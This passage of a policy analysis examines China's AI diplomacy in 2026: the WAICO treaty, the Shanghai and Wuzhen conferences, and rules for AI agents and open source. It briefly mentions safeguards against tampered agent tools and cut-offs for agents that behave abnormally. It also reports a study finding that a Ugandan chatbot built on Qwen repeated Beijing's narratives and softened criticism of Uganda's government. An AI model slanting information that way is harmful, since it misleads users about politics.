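There is some tension between WAICO and the rest of the chair's statement, which warns that global AI governance is becoming fragmented and gives the UN the central role. WAICO adds another institution outside the UN to a crowded field. China says it will support the UN's work and stay in contact with other bodies. This could work if WAICO keeps to training and technical help. But if its members adopted standards that conflict with those of established bodies, companies could face competing rules.

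The official announcements set out the organisation's aims, principles and seat, but not its organs, voting rules or budget, or the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. These details will largely decide how much power China has as host. China would have more influence over a Shanghai secretariat that depended on Chinese money than over one that answered to an assembly with equal votes and shared costs. Part of the structure may still be open to negotiation, since Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered at the conference to host a regional office for Central Asia.

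Governments usually sign a treaty of this kind to show that they intend to join, and a later domestic step, such as ratification, makes the commitment binding. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). China was the first country to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reported. Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a resolution accepting the agreement. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported that the resolution requires the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

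Those are the only two approvals reported by late November, out of 38 founding members. WAICO was not yet operating, and on 9 November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, still spoke of preparing it and bringing it into operation, Xinhua reported.

### How far it might reach

In her comment for DigiChina, Schaefer describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She accepts that it has real appeal, because many of those countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in writing. But she points out that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been especially successful, and she will not be convinced until a broader range of countries signs.

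The signings since July have not met that test. Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia have signed, but no major Western economy has. How broad WAICO's membership needs to be depends on its purpose. With 38 developing and middle-income countries, it could do useful work training officials and sharing open models, but to set world standards it would need the countries where most of the leading companies are based, and at present it has only China.

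Chinese scholars begin their case with who is missing from existing institutions. Xiao cites a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI, which argues that countries are increasingly divided by their ability to shape the technology's future, as well as by access to it. In her view, export controls on chips and restrictions on data widen the gap, and separate national rulebooks raise costs for everyone. She also argues that governance succeeds through institutions that can carry out what countries declare. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, similarly wrote in November that developing countries are seriously under-represented and that technology is moving faster than the rules.

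Much of this argument is persuasive, and people who distrust the Chinese government can accept it. It supports having an institution in which poorer countries have a say, but it does not show that the institution should be based in Shanghai or be outside the UN. By Xiao's standard, WAICO's value will depend on what it carries out.

Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity above its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is developing a language model based on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters. The chair's statement calls for respect for cultural differences in AI, but it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project. WAICO's members are unlikely to face the same problem, because the dispute over Taiwan is about sovereignty, but they might face a milder version if they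 wanted models that discussed subjects Beijing censors.

The participating governments talked more about practical benefits. Российская газета, the Russian government's official newspaper, lists preventing digital inequality among WAICO's aims in *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026). An AI-generated summary from the business news outlet Caixin Global records what several leaders asked for at the conference. Tokayev wanted governance to cover the whole supply chain, from chips to ethics. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted help against online fraud and human trafficking. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access for developing countries to advanced models and computing power.

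China can meet the request for models fairly easily, because its companies already publish many of theirs. Computing power is harder to provide, because American restrictions limit China's own supply of the most advanced chips and Chinese companies need the ones they have. The NDRC plan promises better access to computing power, but Xi's three main offers were training, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system.

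## How the two divide the work: the evidence of 2026

No published Chinese policy document or academic study appears to say what each conference is for, so any division of work has to be inferred from what happened at each. The events of 2026 are useful evidence because both conferences took up AI agents and open-source AI.

Three explanations are plausible. The conferences may divide the work by subject, in which case China would launch its AI proposals in Shanghai, and Wuzhen would keep to internet matters such as network security and data. They may instead divide it by partner, with governments in Shanghai and companies and technical bodies in Wuzhen. The same subject could then come up at both, but states would make their agreements in Shanghai while companies and engineers worked on the details in Wuzhen. Or there may be no plan, only ministries that each want their own conference. The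 two conferences would then repeat each other a lot, and each ministry would save its announcements for the one where it has most control.

Wuzhen's main document of 2026 was about AI, so it is hard to argue that the two conferences divide their work strictly by subject. The division might still hold loosely if Wuzhen dealt with the parts of AI that most resemble the internet. AI agents are a good test of this, because connecting them raises the internet's old problems of names, addresses and shared protocols.

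### AI agents from May to November

Many tasks that people want agents to do involve more than one company. *从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案* (Xu, 2026) reports an example that Zhang Wu, a security specialist at Ant Group, gave at Wuzhen. An assistant told to buy a coffee every Monday has to call another company's service, use an account and pay. It might get the order wrong, or someone might have tampered with one of its tools. Ant's solution is to keep the account credentials away from the agent and have a separate gateway check each action against the task, time and amount that the user approved. This is harder across several companies, which need common standards for identity and permissions and have to agree on who is responsible for security.

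On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued "implementation opinions" that set China's domestic policy on AI agents. The opinions sort decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may make alone, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The user keeps the final say even over the agent's own decisions. In sensitive sectors, regulators determine where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and recalls. Office work and entertainment rely more on self-assessment and the industry's own rules. The opinions also set out 19 typical uses, according to the World Internet Conference's website.

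Among their less prominent items, the opinions call for China to take an active part in developing international standards, to explore a platform where agents can register a digital identity, and to encourage large companies to write rules for themselves. The CAC took up international standards at the Shanghai conference in July, and the platform and the company rules came out at the Wuzhen conference in November.

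The Shanghai text is the Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents. The CAC, with partners it did not name, proposed the initiative at the conference's main forum on 17 July. Hu Naying of CAICT explained the title to China's state broadcaster, saying that trust requires a common way to establish an agent's identity, interconnection requires common network protocols, and interoperability requires common standards for interfaces and for the meaning of what agents exchange.

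Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, published the full ten-point text. It calls on countries to invest in research on agent identity, write open international standards together and build shared infrastructure. It also calls for using agents first on global problems such as climate change, public health and poverty, for security rules that cover an agent's whole life cycle, and for giving developing countries infrastructure, open-source tools, training and money. Two of the points are more political, calling for respect for countries' different data laws and "governance models and value choices".

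CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*, a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, points out that the initiative is not a binding agreement. The initiative also names no body to write the standards and sets no deadline or budget.

The launch in Shanghai doesn't fit any strict division between the conferences. If they divided the work by partner, a proposal about protocols and interfaces would have gone to the engineers in Wuzhen. If each ministry used only its own conference, the CAC would have waited for Wuzhen, which its director chairs. A division by subject would explain the launch, since agents are a form of AI, but not Wuzhen's forum on agents in November. The initiative even ends with the Wuzhen Summit's slogan, a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". The most likely explanation is timing, since Xi was about to address a large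 foreign audience in Shanghai and Wuzhen was more than three months away.

The title of the Wuzhen forum on 4 November repeated the initiative's three terms, and Wang Jingtao, a CAC deputy director, spoke there. According to Science and Technology Daily, the forum issued another cooperation initiative, on an "intelligent internet" that would connect agents as well as people and devices. Like the July text, it calls for open, non-discriminatory and transparent international standards. Wang Xiaoyun, the chief engineer of China Mobile, said the number of connections could grow from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions or even trillions. Bo Zhaoyi, from a technical centre under the Party's cyberspace office, said that so many agents would need identifiers, addresses and a way to find each other. This is recognisably internet engineering, which gives some support to the looser division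 by subject.

Wuzhen also went further than Shanghai in two practical ways. The forum launched a platform for registering agents and looking up their identities, and 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent, Ant and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline convention with eight measures. The convention covers risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for agents that behave abnormally, Science and Technology Daily reported. Both are early steps, and Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, said that connecting agents across companies and platforms was still in technical trials.

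The evidence on agents partly supports the division by partner, because the CAC appealed to other countries in July and companies made promises in November. But Shanghai had technical discussions too. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes smaller sessions there on how to govern agents. The questions Sacks took from the conference included whether one country's agents could work with another's, and under which standards. The May opinions explain the sequence better than fixed roles do, because the CAC had a programme for agents and used each conference in turn to advance it.

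Much of the detailed work on standards happens elsewhere. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an International Telecommunication Union initiative on identity for humans and agents, attended the Wuzhen conference for the first time. In Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), Comparin suggests that Chinese and American firms work with European partners on protocols and safeguards. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source software, already has a foundation for agents, which announced projects from OpenAI and Alibaba in October. Companies that want their agents to work with American ones probably have more reason to send engineers to that foundation than to Wuzhen or Shanghai.

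### Open source at both conferences

Open-source AI is even harder to assign to one conference. Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to it in Shanghai, where the NDRC's action plan also promoted it, and the Wuzhen Summit then made it the theme. Xinhua's September preview, *China's World Internet Conference summit to focus on open-source AI* (2026), presented the theme as following from broader Chinese efforts and cited the July plan as its example. This shows that state media treated the two events as parts of one campaign, though it does not prove that officials planned them together.

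The message stayed the same even though the policy was under some strain. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that Xi's commitment was notable because many people doubted that Chinese companies could keep publishing their best models. Rising training costs make it more tempting to charge for access, and more capable models are riskier to release. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites July press reports that the authorities were considering export controls on advanced models. Yet the heads of Chinese AI companies told Alvin Wang Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing.

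The ministries did not use Wuzhen and Shanghai to argue over open source, though they may have done so in private. The CAC's side was as enthusiastic about it as the economic planning agency. In November, 中国网信杂志, a magazine on cyberspace affairs, described open source as China's "clear and firm" choice. If the ministries were using the conferences to pursue separate policies, they might be expected to disagree publicly on this issue, because an economic planning agency wants Chinese models to spread and a regulator responsible for security has reasons to be more careful.

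The magazine also reports that the World Internet Conference's training academy ran a series of events at Wuzhen to help developing countries benefit from open source. Training for developing countries was one of Xi's main offers in Shanghai, so the two conferences overlap in the help they offer as well as in their messages.

This weakens the case for a division by partner, as does the meeting of ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries at Wuzhen. Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft exhibited in Wuzhen, Global Times reported, but Shanghai has a much larger trade fair, so companies are not concentrated in Wuzhen either. The evidence better supports a narrower distinction, since China held the ceremony in Shanghai when it wanted governments to sign a treaty.

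### What the keynote speakers show

Chinese officials pay close attention to which leader attends an event, so the main speaker's rank is a rough measure of the event's political importance. The table covers Xi's appearance at Wuzhen in 2015 and the main keynotes since Shanghai added its diplomatic meeting. For 2025, China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports the Shanghai speech, and WIPO's *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video* and Fan (2025) report the Wuzhen speech.

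| Year | Conference | Most senior Chinese speaker in person | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Wuzhen | Xi Jinping | President and Party leader |
| 2024 | Shanghai | Li Qiang | Premier |
| 2024 | Wuzhen | Ding Xuexiang | Vice-premier |
| 2025 | Shanghai | Li Qiang | Premier |
| 2025 | Wuzhen | Li Shulei | Politburo member and head of the Party's Publicity Department |
| 2026 | Shanghai | Xi Jinping | President and Party leader |
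| 2026 | Wuzhen | Li Qiang | Premier |

Shanghai had the more senior speaker in each year from 2024 to 2026. But Wuzhen's speaker was a vice-premier in 2024, the propaganda chief in 2025 and then, in a step up, Premier Li Qiang in 2026. The leadership would have had little reason to send Li there to talk about AI if it had decided that Shanghai should replace Wuzhen as the place for AI diplomacy.

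Li Shulei's job may be more informative than his rank. He heads the Party's Publicity Department, where the CAC's director is one of his deputies, so the 2025 Wuzhen keynote came from the Party's propaganda system. The 2024 and 2026 keynotes came from the government, which makes 2025 look like the exception, though one year's choice of speaker is weak evidence.

The rank of the leaders who attend a conference is weak evidence of its purpose. A leader may attend because of a particular event, and in 2026 Xi had an obvious one, the signing of the WAICO agreement. Li Qiang's personal ties do not settle the matter either, because he has been both governor of Zhejiang, where Wuzhen is, and Party secretary of Shanghai.

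### The foreign ministry's part

The foreign ministry has a clearer role in Shanghai. Its coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, answered questions at the conference's press briefing on 7 July 2026. Sun said China had "built a platform for international exchange and cooperation on the basis of" the Shanghai conference, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). Sun added that representatives of dozens of countries and international organisations would attend the High-Level Meeting. Nine days later the foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

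Sun's description is the closest to an official statement of Shanghai's role. But Sun did not describe the role as Shanghai's alone, and the ministry's account of the briefing does not mention Wuzhen. The ministry also promotes Wuzhen. When the summit opened on 3 November, ministry spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about it by making much the same points as Li Qiang had in his speech that morning, including opposition to "digital iron curtains", as Tao and Yin reported.

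The ministry conducts some of its AI diplomacy outside both conferences. China proposed its AI+ International Cooperation Initiative in September 2025 at a meeting on the Global Development Initiative, another of Xi's diplomatic programmes (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative*, 2025). Xi had also launched the Global AI Governance Initiative outside the two conferences. Chinese diplomats seem to choose whichever meeting has the right guests at the right time, much as the CAC did with its proposal on agents.

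### Sovereignty and rights

The two conferences also share a view of who should govern AI, and critics object to it wherever China presents it. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), Yaqiu Wang argues that China's proposals put states first, give little attention to anyone outside government and make no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information. One of Wang's examples is the Shanghai action plan of 2025, which calls for respect for national sovereignty and protection of privacy but does not mention freedom of expression or access to information. The CAC's request for respect for different governance models fits the same pattern.

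Wang is also concerned about the models themselves. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and the resulting restrictions can remain when a foreign developer adapts a Chinese model. Wang cites a China Media Project study, which found that a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The chatbot may well be the farming assistant that Xinhua presented in November as an example of how open source can help poorer countries.

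China replies that sovereignty protects weaker countries. The Global AI Governance Initiative calls on anyone supplying AI to another country to respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. The Chinese text, on the website of Shanghai's development and reform commission, makes respect for human rights and interests a condition of AI development and welcomes companies, civil organisations and individuals into governance. Mao Ning added at the time of the Wuzhen Summit that technology should "enhance people's capabilities" and expand their choices. On this view, a lack of computing power or trained specialists is a more urgent problem for a country than the wording of a declaration on free expression.

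This is a serious argument about relations between states. A small country has good reason to fear dependence on a few foreign companies, and DigiChina editor Johanna Costigan points out that most countries have no leading AI developer of their own. But the argument is not an answer to Wang's point about people whose own government restricts what they can read or say. Sovereignty gives that government more protection, and its citizens benefit less from access to a model that avoids the subjects they need to discuss.

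The Ugandan case is also a problem by China's own standards. The initiative opposes manipulating opinion abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese model bringing Beijing's version of events into another country's public debate. Developers can retrain an open model to remove the bias, but Wang reports that some who tried with DeepSeek's models failed and others did not bother.
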